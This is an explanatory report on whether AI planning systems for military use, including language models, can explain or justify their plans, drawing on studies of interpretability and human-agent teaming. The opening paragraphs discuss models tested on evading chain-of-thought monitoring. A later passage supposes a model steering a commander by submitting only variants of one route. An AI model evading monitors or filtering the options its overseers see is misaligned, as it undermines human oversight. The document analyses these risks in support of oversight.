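OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, 2026, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect what a model is doing, here by reading its stated reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. The monitoring tests show that a more capable model is not necessarily easier to monitor, but they weren't about plans, so they don't show that a staff using Astra would get false justifications. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

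Astra reportedly uses a "looped Transformer," which can pass its internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next word (Fortune, 2026). Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. METR's result depends on models having to write in order to calculate, and a network that can calculate more between words has to write less of its reasoning down.

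### Checking the plan instead of the reasoning

Valmeekam and colleagues recommend that users in safety-critical fields have a third party verify a model's solutions rather than rely on its reasoning text. In 2024, several of them had proposed a way to do this for plans, called LLM-Modulo. A language model suggests a plan, and separate software checks it. If the plan fails, the software can report the error and the model can try again.

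For the convoy, the checker would use the written model of actions and conditions from earlier sections. If the language model proposes driving north, the checker finds that "bridge can carry loaded trucks" is false when the drive begins, rejects the plan and returns the unmet condition. The language model then proposes strengthening the bridge first. Every condition now holds, and the convoy reaches the depot in 10 hours. The checker never uses the language model's justification, so the check works whether or not that justification is faithful.

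But the checker approved the northern route, even though the southern route is faster at 7 hours, because it tests only whether a plan is valid. To catch the mistake, the software would have to compare the plan with others or include a symbolic planner that can find the fastest one.

The language model could instead translate the staff's documents into a written model and leave the planning to the symbolic planner. Young describes a similar method, *Faithful CoT* by Lyu and colleagues, which turns a question into a computer program and runs it to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the system solved the translated question. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended problems that nobody can translate into symbols.

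The translation can also be wrong. If the language model copied a load limit of 15 tonnes as 50, the planner would reason correctly from the wrong limit and return a four-hour plan for the northern road. The wrong number would be in a table, though, where an engineer could spot it.

These arrangements supply different parts of what a commander might ask for:

| Arrangement | Why the plan should work | Why it beats an alternative | How the system arrived at it |
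|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's stated reasoning alone | Claims that someone has to check | Claims that someone has to check | A partial account that may be false |
| Language model proposes, checker verifies | Yes, for the conditions in the written model | Only for alternatives that the checker also receives | No |
| Language model translates, symbolic planner plans | Yes, for the conditions in the written model | Yes, by planning again with the alternative | The planner's part, but not the translation |

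For most decisions about a single plan, the first two columns matter more to a commander than the third. A checker gives her better grounds for approving a plan than a well-written paragraph does, but only on matters that somebody has written into the model.

Not knowing how the system chose can still cause trouble when the language model selects which plans people see. If the request includes the commander's preference for the northern road, the model might submit three versions of the northern plan with different start times and groups of engineers. All three would pass the checker, which tests only the plans it receives, so no one would see a plan for the southern road.

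## Does requiring explanations make plans worse?

An army that can't rely on a language model's stated reasons could insist on planning systems whose workings people can follow. DARPA expected more explainable systems to perform worse. Its 2016 call for proposals included a chart that ranked machine-learning methods by performance and explainability. Neural networks were highest for performance and lowest for explainability, decision trees were the reverse, and the other methods fell in between.

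Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in 2019 and called it "notional," so it illustrated an idea rather than measured results. They wrote that the highest-performing methods are "often" the least explainable.

Rudin objects that the chart has no data behind it and no units on either axis. Drawing a real version would require choosing which algorithms to compare, and she doubts it would be fair to set a 1984 decision-tree method against a 2018 deep network. She calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. She and DARPA therefore disagree mostly about how common the trade-off is.

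### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin's best evidence comes from predictions based on tables of data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared seven kinds of model on data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Each model received 23 facts about a borrower and predicted whether the borrower would default. Five of the results were:

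| Model | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (each tree corrects the ones before it) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the facts) | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model, which people can read | 73.8% |

The margins of error are around two percentage points, so the order means little. A single decision tree with seven endpoints reached about 72 percent, and a computer found it in 8.1 seconds. FICO had released the data for a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, because the organizers didn't expect an interpretable model to do as well.

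The statistician Leo Breiman named this pattern the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same murder. Let $L(f)$ be the error of model $f$, and let $f^*$ be the best model in a large class $F$. The *Rashomon set* contains every model that is nearly as good:

$$R = \{ f \in F : L(f) \leq L(f^*) + \varepsilon \},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the extra error that the user will tolerate. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that a large set probably includes some simple models. Suppose every complicated model has a simpler one within distance $\delta$ that behaves almost identically. If ten separate balls of radius $\delta$ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball contains a simple model, so there are at least ten simple models that perform well.

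Noise helps explain why the set is often large. If two borrowers have identical records but one repays and the other defaults, no model can predict both outcomes correctly from those records. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), complicated models tend to fit accidents in noisy training data. Analysts then see them do badly on new cases and tend to switch to simpler models, a larger share of which are about as good as each other.

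### From loans to military operations

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits her argument by separating noisy problems from those in which the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. The Rashomon effect may be weaker on the second kind. She puts vision and language in this category, and complex neural networks dominate both.

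Planning has features of both. Once the convoy's planner knows the roads, the load limit and the engineers' speed, there is no noise in the travel times, which are 7 hours by the southern road and 10 by the northern one. Chess is similar, because the rules determine what each move does. But a battle is extremely noisy, so a good plan can fail through bad luck.

But even when the outcome of a battle is noisy, one plan can be better than another. Suppose one plan would succeed 80 percent of the time and a simpler one 75 percent. Nobody could tell them apart from a single battle, yet an army that chose the simpler plan in 100 such battles could expect five more defeats. The argument also depends on simple models closely approximating complicated ones. That is plausible for a prediction based on 23 facts, but less so for a policy that chooses dozens of actions in sequence, where small errors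 can add up.

The argument carries over best to choosing between *plans*. When several plans are about equally good, a staff can pick the one that is easiest to explain and lose very little. If an eastern road took 7.2 hours, and travel estimates were often wrong by half an hour, the commander could choose whichever of the eastern and southern roads she understood better. By the system's estimates, this would add at most 12 minutes to the trip. The northern road is three hours slower, so she couldn't treat it as about equally good.

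An army can test whether requiring explanations makes plans worse. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb for prediction: if several very different algorithms perform about equally well, a simple and accurate model may well exist. In her 2018 paper, Rudin suggests requiring any organization that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. A defense department could include this requirement in a contract for planning software. The vendor would run its opaque planner and an interpretable one on the same few hundred simulated operations, and the department would see how much better the opaque planner's plans were, if at all.

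### When explanation improves the system

In their 2021 retrospective on the DARPA program, its managers and lead evaluator went further and wrote that explainability can improve performance. Their reasoning is that a system trained to give explanations receives extra guidance about what matters. For the convoy, developers might train a network to name the obstacle on each road as well as choose a route, by minimizing

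$$L = L_{\text{route}} + \mu L_{\text{reason}},$$

where the two terms measure its errors on each task and $\mu$ sets how much the reasons count. A network that has to name weak bridges may be less likely to learn a shortcut such as always avoiding the north.

That is plausible, but the retrospective gives no figures for the improvement and says it may not happen in every case. The value of the extra guidance also depends on the quality of the reasons in the training data. If officers wrote those reasons, the network would learn to look for what officers already look for. A network can also get better at both tasks without basing its choice of route on the reasons it gives, so better performance wouldn't mean that its explanations were faithful.

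Rudin reports that her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by reading its models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. Power engineers could follow the models, so they could comment on them.

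A planning staff could benefit in the same way. An engineer who spotted a wrong load limit in a readable planning system could correct it before the next convoy. These corrections add up with repeated use, so the benefit is probably larger for supply runs than for a river crossing that an army plans once.

### Three demands with different costs

A requirement for explanation could affect the convoy in any of these ways:

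| What the army requires | What the system proposes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the plan it has chosen | South, 7 hours | Time to produce and read the explanation |
| A plan that uses the road the commander expects | Strengthen the bridge, then north, 10 hours | 3 hours |
| A planner that people can read | Whatever the readable planner finds | Any loss from using a simpler planner |

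The rules armed forces have adopted mostly don't distinguish between these, though the choice between them can matter more than whether the rule uses the word "explainable."

### Explaining a plan the system has already chosen

If the system picks the plan first and explains it afterwards, the explanation doesn't affect the plan's quality. Explaining takes extra time, typically a few seconds in Krarup and colleagues' replanning tests but nearly two hours in one of Chakraborti and colleagues' searches for a minimal explanation.

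Whether an explanation is worth the delay depends on the mistakes it prevents. Suppose one proposed route in ten is a mistake that delays the convoy by three hours, and an explanation lets the commander catch 60 percent of these mistakes. It saves an average of $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 3 = 0.18$ hours per convoy, or about 11 minutes, before counting any good routes she rejects by mistake. An explanation that takes one minute is worth the wait, but if it delayed departure by half an hour, convoys would arrive later on average than with no explanation.

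Requiring an explanation makes more sense when a mistake could kill people, or when the staff can read the explanation while the trucks are loading. A delay of a few minutes matters little in a headquarters with a day to plan.

### Proposing only what people expect

An *explicable plan* is one that the system chooses because it matches what the user expects, so that it needs little explanation. Such a plan can be worse than one the user doesn't expect. If the system sends the convoy north because the commander expects it to, engineers have to strengthen the bridge first, and the trucks arrive after 10 hours instead of 7.

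Even that plan wouldn't look right to her, because she thinks the bridge is sound and would see the engineers' six hours of work as pointless. If the software measured surprise by how much time she believes a plan wastes, the southern road would waste 3 hours and the northern plan 6, so the southern road would be both more explicable and faster. Developers who want explicable plans have to decide what should match the user's expectations, and a poor choice can produce a plan that is both slow and confusing.

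Sreedharan and colleagues describe a way to weigh explicability against explanation. A *balanced plan* consists of a plan $\pi$ and an explanation $E$ that together minimize

$$\alpha\, C(\pi) + \beta\, C(E) + \gamma\, I(\pi, E).$$

Here $C(\pi)$ is the cost of carrying out the plan, $C(E)$ is the cost of giving and understanding the explanation, and $I(\pi, E)$ is a penalty for whatever still puzzles the user afterwards. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term matters.

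Their example is a robot searching a damaged building while a commander watches from outside with an old map. The commander expects it to take a corridor that fire has blocked. The robot knows a better way through a passage that the commander wrongly believes is blocked. It could also clear a pile of rubble, which both of them know about but which takes a lot of effort. The robot has three sensible options:

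| Route | Facts the robot explains | Best route for the robot? | Best route on the commander's corrected map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the rubble | None | No | No |
| Through the rubble | The expected corridor is blocked | No | Yes |
| Through the open passage | The expected corridor is blocked, and the passage is clear | Yes | Yes |

When Sreedharan and colleagues set the penalty for communicating one fact very high, at 50 units, the best balanced plan was for the robot to clear the rubble and explain nothing. With a low penalty, the robot would do better to take its preferred route and explain both facts.

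The example shows how the trade-off works but doesn't measure its size in practice, and measurements on realistic military problems are hard to find. For the convoy, explaining is clearly better, because telling the commander about the bridge takes a few seconds and saves three hours. Even if each minute of her attention were worth ten minutes of the convoy's time, explaining would still be better as long as it took less than 18 minutes. An explicable plan makes more sense when a unit is under radio silence, or when hundreds of soldiers have to coordinate with a vehicle that has no time to brief them.

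Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a version that gives up no plan quality. The system considers only its optimal plans and picks the one that needs the least explanation. If an eastern road also took exactly 7 hours and the commander already knew about it, this method might choose that road because it needed less explanation. An army could reasonably require this much of any planner that can find several equally good plans.

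### Making the planner itself readable

Requiring a planner to be readable affects every plan it makes. Suppose the convoy's planner follows one rule: take the northern road if the bridge can carry the load, and otherwise go south. Tonight the rule gives the best answer. But on another night, engineers could strengthen the bridge in 2 hours, which would bring the northern route down to 6 hours. The planner would still send the trucks south, and they would arrive an hour later than necessary. If this happened to one convoy in ten, the rule would delay convoys by an average of 6 minutes.

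A second rule, which sends the trucks north if engineers can finish in under 3 hours, would recover those minutes but make the planner slightly harder to read. For prediction, Rudin puts a price on this choice by looking for the model that minimizes

$$\text{share of errors} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra condition is worth adding only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. A planning staff could measure time instead of errors. If officers would give up 3 minutes per convoy to have one fewer rule, they should keep the second rule, which saves 6 minutes, and leave out any rule that saves only 1.

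A short list of rules works well for a choice between two roads. For a division's attack, even the best such list might leave out far too much, and finding it could be very hard computationally. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models often pose harder computational problems than opaque ones. She also cites work in image recognition, where simple rules about pixels make no sense. Researchers built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical heads, feathers and other features, and these networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. A planner might likewise be readable in a form that suits its task without being a short list of rules.

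Saulières lists 54 works on directly learning a readable policy. Of these, 12 use rules, 10 use decision trees and only 3 use programs. The largest group, with 20, uses *hierarchical* policies, in which a high-level policy chooses among subtasks and a low-level policy carries out each one. Researchers originally developed this structure to improve performance on tasks that can be split up, so readability and performance don't always conflict.

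Three of the hierarchical methods combine learning with a symbolic planner. The planner writes the high-level plan, and a learned policy carries out each step. For the convoy, the planner would choose the southern road from written facts, while neural networks steered the trucks. The commander could question the choice of road using any of the methods for symbolic planners, and she would seldom need an explanation of the steering. This arrangement seems the most promising for military planning because it requires readable reasons only for the decisions that officers review. The high-level plan could still fail if a learned policy performed its step poorly.

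Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of readable and neural policies on the same realistic operations, which would be the most useful evidence. Without one, an army shouldn't assume that the neural policy would perform better. In Corbett's AGAMOTTO experiment, four of the five versions of a neural policy killed no enemy soldiers, and a few sensible hand-written rules would very likely have done at least as well.

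Complicated systems also lose some of their advantage when busy people have to enter their data. Rudin notes that COMPAS, which American courts use to predict rearrest, depends on more than 130 factors. She reports that a model with three rules, which uses only age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73 percent. A planning system that needed hundreds of hand-entered facts could do better in a test, where the data is clean, than in a headquarters, where staff enter it in a hurry.

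### Plans that no human would devise

Requiring explanations could do the most harm when a machine plans better than any person, because its best plans may depend on ideas that nobody has had. Chess provides a way to study this. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It still shares many ideas with human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the activity of its neural network.

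Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players don't have. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activations along the continuation it preferred, $z_t^+$, with those along a worse one, $z_t^-$. They then looked for a list of weights $v$, most of them zero, such that

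$$v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^-$$

at every step $t$. Such a list represents something that is present at least as strongly throughout the better plan as in the worse one. (For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.)

The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each candidate concept and kept only the concepts that helped it choose better moves. This removed 97.6 percent of them. A test of whether the concepts were new compared with human games removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests. Some that failed may never have been real concepts, but the figure suggests that a person could learn only a small part of what this method finds.

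Schut and colleagues taught some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
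| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on 8, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

Four grandmasters are a very small sample, and no comparison group practiced on other puzzles. The later puzzles may have been easier for some concepts. The grandmasters may also have learned only to expect strange answers, and so looked for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players at this level are less prone to it, since they look for unusual ideas all the time. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

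The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves without any explanation in words and worked out the ideas themselves. They still missed more than half of the later puzzles. The study suggests that experts can learn from plans beyond their own ability, but it doesn't show that a machine can state the reasons for those plans.

Two of the positions show how requiring explanations could make plans worse. In one, White's queen and rooks were threatening Black's weakened king, and most players would have pressed the attack. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, this was the only plan that kept White's advantage. If AlphaZero had been limited to moves that people expected, it would have lost that advantage.

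In the other position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first moved it two squares farther, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later sacrifice its queen and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. A plan that nobody would have thought of can therefore still have a short contrastive explanation, in this case an answer to "Why not go straight there?" that any strong player could check on a board.

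Such plans would be much harder to assess in war than in chess, where both players see every piece and the rules never change. The grandmasters also had strong reasons to believe AlphaZero's moves were good, since programs like it had beaten human players for years. A military policy learns in a simulator that may be wrong about the enemy. When it proposes something bizarre, officers can't tell from the plan alone whether it is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the simulator. An explanation is therefore probably worth more to a commander than to a grandmaster, even if requiring one rules out some brilliant plans that nobody could have justified.

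### A worse planner can make a better team

A loss in plan quality doesn't necessarily mean worse results, because the commander may reject some of the bad plans. Whether she rejects enough of them depends on four quantities. Let $q$ be the share of the system's plans that are right, $c$ the share of bad plans that she rejects, and $f$ the share of good plans that she rejects by mistake. When she rejects a plan, she uses one from her staff, which is right with probability $h$. The team then gets it right with probability

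$$T = q(1-f) + qfh + (1-q)ch.$$

The terms cover good plans she accepts, good plans she replaces with another good one, and bad plans she replaces with a good one.

Take some invented figures. An opaque planner is right 90 percent of the time, and the commander always accepts its plans. A planner that explains itself is right only 85 percent of the time, but its explanations help her reject 60 percent of the bad plans, at the price of rejecting 5 percent of the good ones. Her staff's own plans are right 70 percent of the time. For the explained planner,

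$$T = 0.85 \times 0.95 + 0.85 \times 0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.15 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \approx 0.900.$$

The explanations make up for the whole five-point loss. Changing the assumptions gives different results:

| Planner | Plans that are right | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Team success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, always accepted | 90% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Explained, less accurate | 85% | 60% | 5% | 90.0% |
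| Explained, less accurate | 85% | 30% | 5% | 86.9% |
| Explained, equally accurate | 90% | 30% | 5% | 90.8% |
| Explained, equally accurate | 90% | 60% | 5% | 92.9% |

If requiring explanations doesn't reduce the planning system's accuracy, a commander who catches only 30 percent of bad plans does slightly better than one who accepts every plan. If it lowers accuracy by five points, she has to catch about 60 percent to do as well as a commander who accepts every plan without an explanation. It would take experiments to find out whether people can do that.

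The comparison favors explanations, because a real commander wouldn't accept every plan from an opaque system. Her staff would wargame the plans first. If wargaming alone let her reject 30 percent of the opaque planner's bad plans and 5 percent of its good ones, her team would be right 90.8 percent of the time. To do as well with the explained planner, she would have to catch about 67 percent of its bad plans.

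The figures also assume that the staff's plan is just as likely to be right when the system is wrong as when it is right, but problems that are hard for the system are often hard for people too. If the staff were right only 40 percent of the time when the system was wrong, then using the planner that is right 85 percent of the time and rejecting 60 percent of its bad plans would produce a right plan 87.3 percent of the time instead of 90.0 percent.

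As planners improve, a commander's review of their plans can start to do harm. Suppose explanations cause no loss of accuracy, the commander rejects 60 percent of bad plans and 5 percent of good ones, and the plans her staff writes to replace them are right 70 percent of the time. If the planner is right 99 percent of the time, most of the plans she rejects will be good, and review will lower the success rate from 99 percent to 97.9 percent. Under these assumptions, review lowers the success rate once the planner is right more than about 96.6 percent of the time.

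A success rate counts all failures equally, though, whether a convoy arrives three hours late or a battalion walks into an ambush. If explanations mainly helped the commander catch plans that would lead to failures as serious as the ambush, requiring them could make sense even if it lowered the success rate.

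## Do explanations help people accept good plans and reject bad ones?

Explanations improve a commander's decisions only if they help her reject bad plans without leading her to reject many good ones. *Misuse* is relying on a system when it is wrong, and *disuse* is not relying on it when it is right. An explanation that only made people more likely to agree would reduce disuse but increase misuse, so a useful experiment has to include bad plans and count both kinds of mistake.

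Teams in DARPA's program mostly tested whether explanations helped people predict a system's behavior or find its faults. Shortly before the program began, the US Army Research Laboratory ran experiments that were closer to a commander's task.

### Choosing between two recommended plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), people directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer interface. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. According to *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a review of the laboratory's research, the experiment used a simplified version of a system for defending a coastal base with air, ground and naval vehicles.

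Each participant completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. At the first level, the interface showed only what the agent proposed to do. The second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added the outcomes it predicted and how uncertain they were. For the convoy, the first level would show "drive south," the second would add the weak bridge as the reason, and the third would add the predicted arrival in 7 hours, plus or minus half an hour.

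The agent's first recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, which participants received as alerts. A participant who always accepted the first recommendation would have been right 62.5 percent of the time, and one who guessed would have been right half the time.

Participants chose better as transparency increased. Barnes and colleagues report that misuse (accepting bad plans) and disuse (rejecting good ones) were both lower at the two higher levels of transparency. This is the most encouraging result in the research on military planning, because participants could not have reduced both mistakes just by agreeing more or less often. Mercado and colleagues found that the extra information didn't increase workload or slow people down.

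A second experiment separated the agent's predictions from its uncertainty about them. Adding the uncertainty improved people's choices, mostly by helping them reject the agent's first choice when it was wrong, but did not raise their trust ratings. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) also reports that trust increased with transparency only up to a point, and that showing uncertainty did not increase it further. Showing uncertainty can be useful without raising trust, since an honest statement of doubt should make people more careful.

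In experiments with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad, however, showing uncertainty did not increase people's trust or their awareness of the situation. Barnes and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out where uncertainty information is useful and how to display it.

The explanations in this line of work mostly describe the plans. In the full base-defense system, the operator can't see the agent's processing but can compare the options on a graph by fuel consumption, time to the target and other measures. An officer can check these comparisons without knowing how the software found the plans. The benefits therefore don't depend on solving the problem of faithfulness, though they aren't evidence that people benefit from an account of the system's computation.

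The evidence is narrow. The Australian defense research organization DST Group counted just five studies that varied the level of transparency and measured the effects, and the same few American researchers worked on most of them.

### One extra fact undid most of the benefit

The Army laboratory also tested explanations on a task much like the convoy example. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments in which each participant guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city, riding in one and supervising the other two, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. When the convoy approached a possible danger, an agent called RoboLeader suggested another route, and the participant had to accept or reject the suggestion.

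While choosing routes, participants also watched camera feeds for hostile targets, read messages meant for other units and answered questions from their headquarters, as an officer in the field would. Some messages from headquarters showed that a route change was unnecessary. RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three missions, and 6 of them were wrong.

The first experiment had 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the reason and how old the information behind it was, such as one hour or six. The average results per participant were:

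| | Suggestion only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Good suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Right decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Rating of trust in the agent | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

People who saw the reason for a suggestion caught 81 percent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 46 percent for those who saw only the suggestion. The first group also rejected slightly more good suggestions, but that difference was not statistically significant. Both groups took about seven and a half seconds per decision.

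These rates can replace the invented ones in the previous section's comparison of an opaque planner that is right 90 percent of the time with an explained one that is right 85 percent of the time. We still assume that the staff's own plans are right 70 percent of the time. The opaque planner's team then succeeds 91.3 percent of the time, using the rates for people who saw only the suggestion. The explained planner's team succeeds 91.2 percent of the time, using the rates for people who saw reasons, so the reasons would almost exactly make up for the planner's lower accuracy.

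Adding the age of the information reversed most of the improvement. Knowing that a report is six hours old ought to help someone decide whether to believe it, but it also makes the decision harder because she has to judge how quickly such reports go out of date. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged complacency, meaning people accepted the agent's suggestion without properly judging it. The increase in wrong acceptances from 1.14 to 2.65 was statistically significant, but the overall drop in right decisions was not. Each group had only 20 people, so another experiment could easily find an effect of a different size.

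In the second experiment, participants had information about the suggested route as well as the current one, and the agent's reasons now had little effect on how often they wrongly accepted its suggestions. A plausible explanation is that the map already showed much of the information in those reasons. For example, a convoy commander who can see a weak-bridge symbol on her map would learn little from a sentence about the bridge.

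Longer explanations may also have led people to miss more hostile targets. In the second experiment, people who saw the reason spotted an average of 47.7 targets, while those who also saw its age spotted 40.3. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). If it is real, a longer route explanation could leave an operator with less attention for threats to her own vehicle.

The researchers also measured each participant's general tendency to be complacent about automation. In the second experiment, less complacent people rejected more wrong suggestions than more complacent people when reasons were available, but the two groups performed about the same without reasons. The same explanation might therefore help one officer and not another, and an average would not show this difference.

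In both lines of experiments, participants had information that the agent had failed to take into account. They were like a commander who knows that engineers have just strengthened the northern bridge, but who can tell that the system's information is outdated only if the system gives the reason for its plan.

The experiments are less informative about the original problem, in which the system has information that the bridge is weak and the commander doesn't. The agents in them were also wrong at least a third of the time. People using a planner that is wrong once in fifty plans would have less reason to stay alert and far less practice at catching mistakes.

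### Trust ratings can point the wrong way

In the first convoy experiment, the group that caught the most wrong suggestions gave the agent the lowest average trust rating. The group that gave it the highest rating saw explanations that included the age of the information, and accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions. If researchers had measured only trust and assumed that more was better, they would have chosen that type of explanation.

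In the base-defense experiment, by contrast, trust rose along with performance, while in the follow-up only performance improved and trust stayed the same. These results are compatible, because whether trust *should* rise depends on how reliable the system is and what people thought of it beforehand. Reading the reasons for 18 suggestions, 6 of them wrong, may well have given participants a more accurate idea of RoboLeader's limits.

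Appropriate trust is therefore hard to measure with a questionnaire. A better measure is the difference between how often people accept good plans and how often they accept bad ones. In the first convoy experiment, people who saw only the suggestions accepted 93 percent of the good ones and 54 percent of the bad ones, a difference of 39 percentage points. People who also saw the reasons accepted 91 percent of the good ones and 19 percent of the bad ones, a difference of 72 points. For people who saw the age of the information as well, the difference was 50 points.

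### Can people check a plan against its written rules?

Some researchers have proposed making autonomous systems understandable by writing down the rules that their plans must obey in formal logic. Signal temporal logic is a language for such rules. For the convoy, a specification might be

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,8]}(\text{convoy at depot}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,8]}\,\neg(\text{convoy on northern bridge}).$$

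$\mathbf{F}_{[0,8]}$ means "at some time in the next 8 hours," $\mathbf{G}_{[0,8]}$ means "at all times in the next 8 hours," $\wedge$ means "and," and $\neg$ means "not." The convoy must reach the depot within 8 hours and stay off the northern bridge.

This formula is short, precise and easy to translate into English, but it's harder to see which bad plans it allows. A convoy that took the southern road to the depot and left without unloading would obey both rules. So would one that drove through a known ambush site on the way. To approve the specification, an officer has to be sure that every plan that obeys it will work.

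In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this. They work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US defense department. They first examined 25 papers that claimed people could understand specifications in temporal logic, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. They then ran an experiment with 62 participants, some from the general public and some with experience in formal logic.

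The task was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to take a flag and bring it home without getting caught by red agents, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 game positions, each with a specification for blue's plans, and chose one of three answers:

- the specification is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins;
- it is invalid, because no plan can obey it;
- it is invalid, because some plan that obeys it loses.

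Participants were right 45 percent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 33 percent, and answering "valid" every time would have scored 50 percent, since half the specifications were valid. The score may slightly understate people's ability to recognize a bad specification, because someone who knew it was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, a pattern of error that would be dangerous in a headquarters. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A staff would make the same mistake if it approved a plan after a single successful wargame.

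Translating each specification from a formula into indented English text or a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants tended to prefer the text. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. An officer who relied on such an expert therefore couldn't use the expert's confidence to decide when to ask for a second opinion.

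The laboratory tried to improve on this in 2024 with *active learning*, a teaching method in which students work with the material instead of just reading it. Fifty-five people each judged ten specifications for a similar game, answering only "valid" or "invalid". Some participants had to demonstrate their reasoning by drawing routes. They had to draw three routes that obeyed the specification and won to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid. For one group, software also checked that each route obeyed the rules.

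| | Judged without drawing | Drew routes | Drew routes, with software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, so participants who drew routes spent about twice as long for no clear benefit. Overall accuracy was 65 percent with two possible answers, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. That is only slightly further above chance than 45 percent with three possible answers, where guessing would have scored 33 percent. The researchers also left out eight people who had apparently given up, which probably raised the averages.

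Drawing three winning routes may even have encouraged people to look for routes that succeed instead of routes that fail, although three successes don't show that a fourth route will succeed. On invalid specifications, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was suicidal and looking for a way it could get itself caught without breaking the rules.

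Software could take over this search. For the convoy, a program could look for a plan that obeys the written rules but breaks one of the commander's other requirements, then show her the truck leaving the depot still loaded. She would then have to judge only one concrete case, which is probably much easier. Earlier research supports this only loosely. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people judged whether a particular sequence of events obeyed a formula. Those people did better than the participants in Siu and colleagues' own study, but they had all worked with formal logic before and had only two answers to choose from.

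These results are a serious problem for the idea that a readable planner needs no separate explanation. All the symbols in the specifications had clear meanings, and in the 2023 experiment no specification was longer than 49 symbols. People could read the rules but could not reliably work out their consequences. A table of actions, conditions and costs could cause the same difficulty once it has more than a few rows. But a commander reviewing a course of action usually has to judge only one plan, not every plan a set of rules allows.

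### Explanations help most when they make a mistake easy to check

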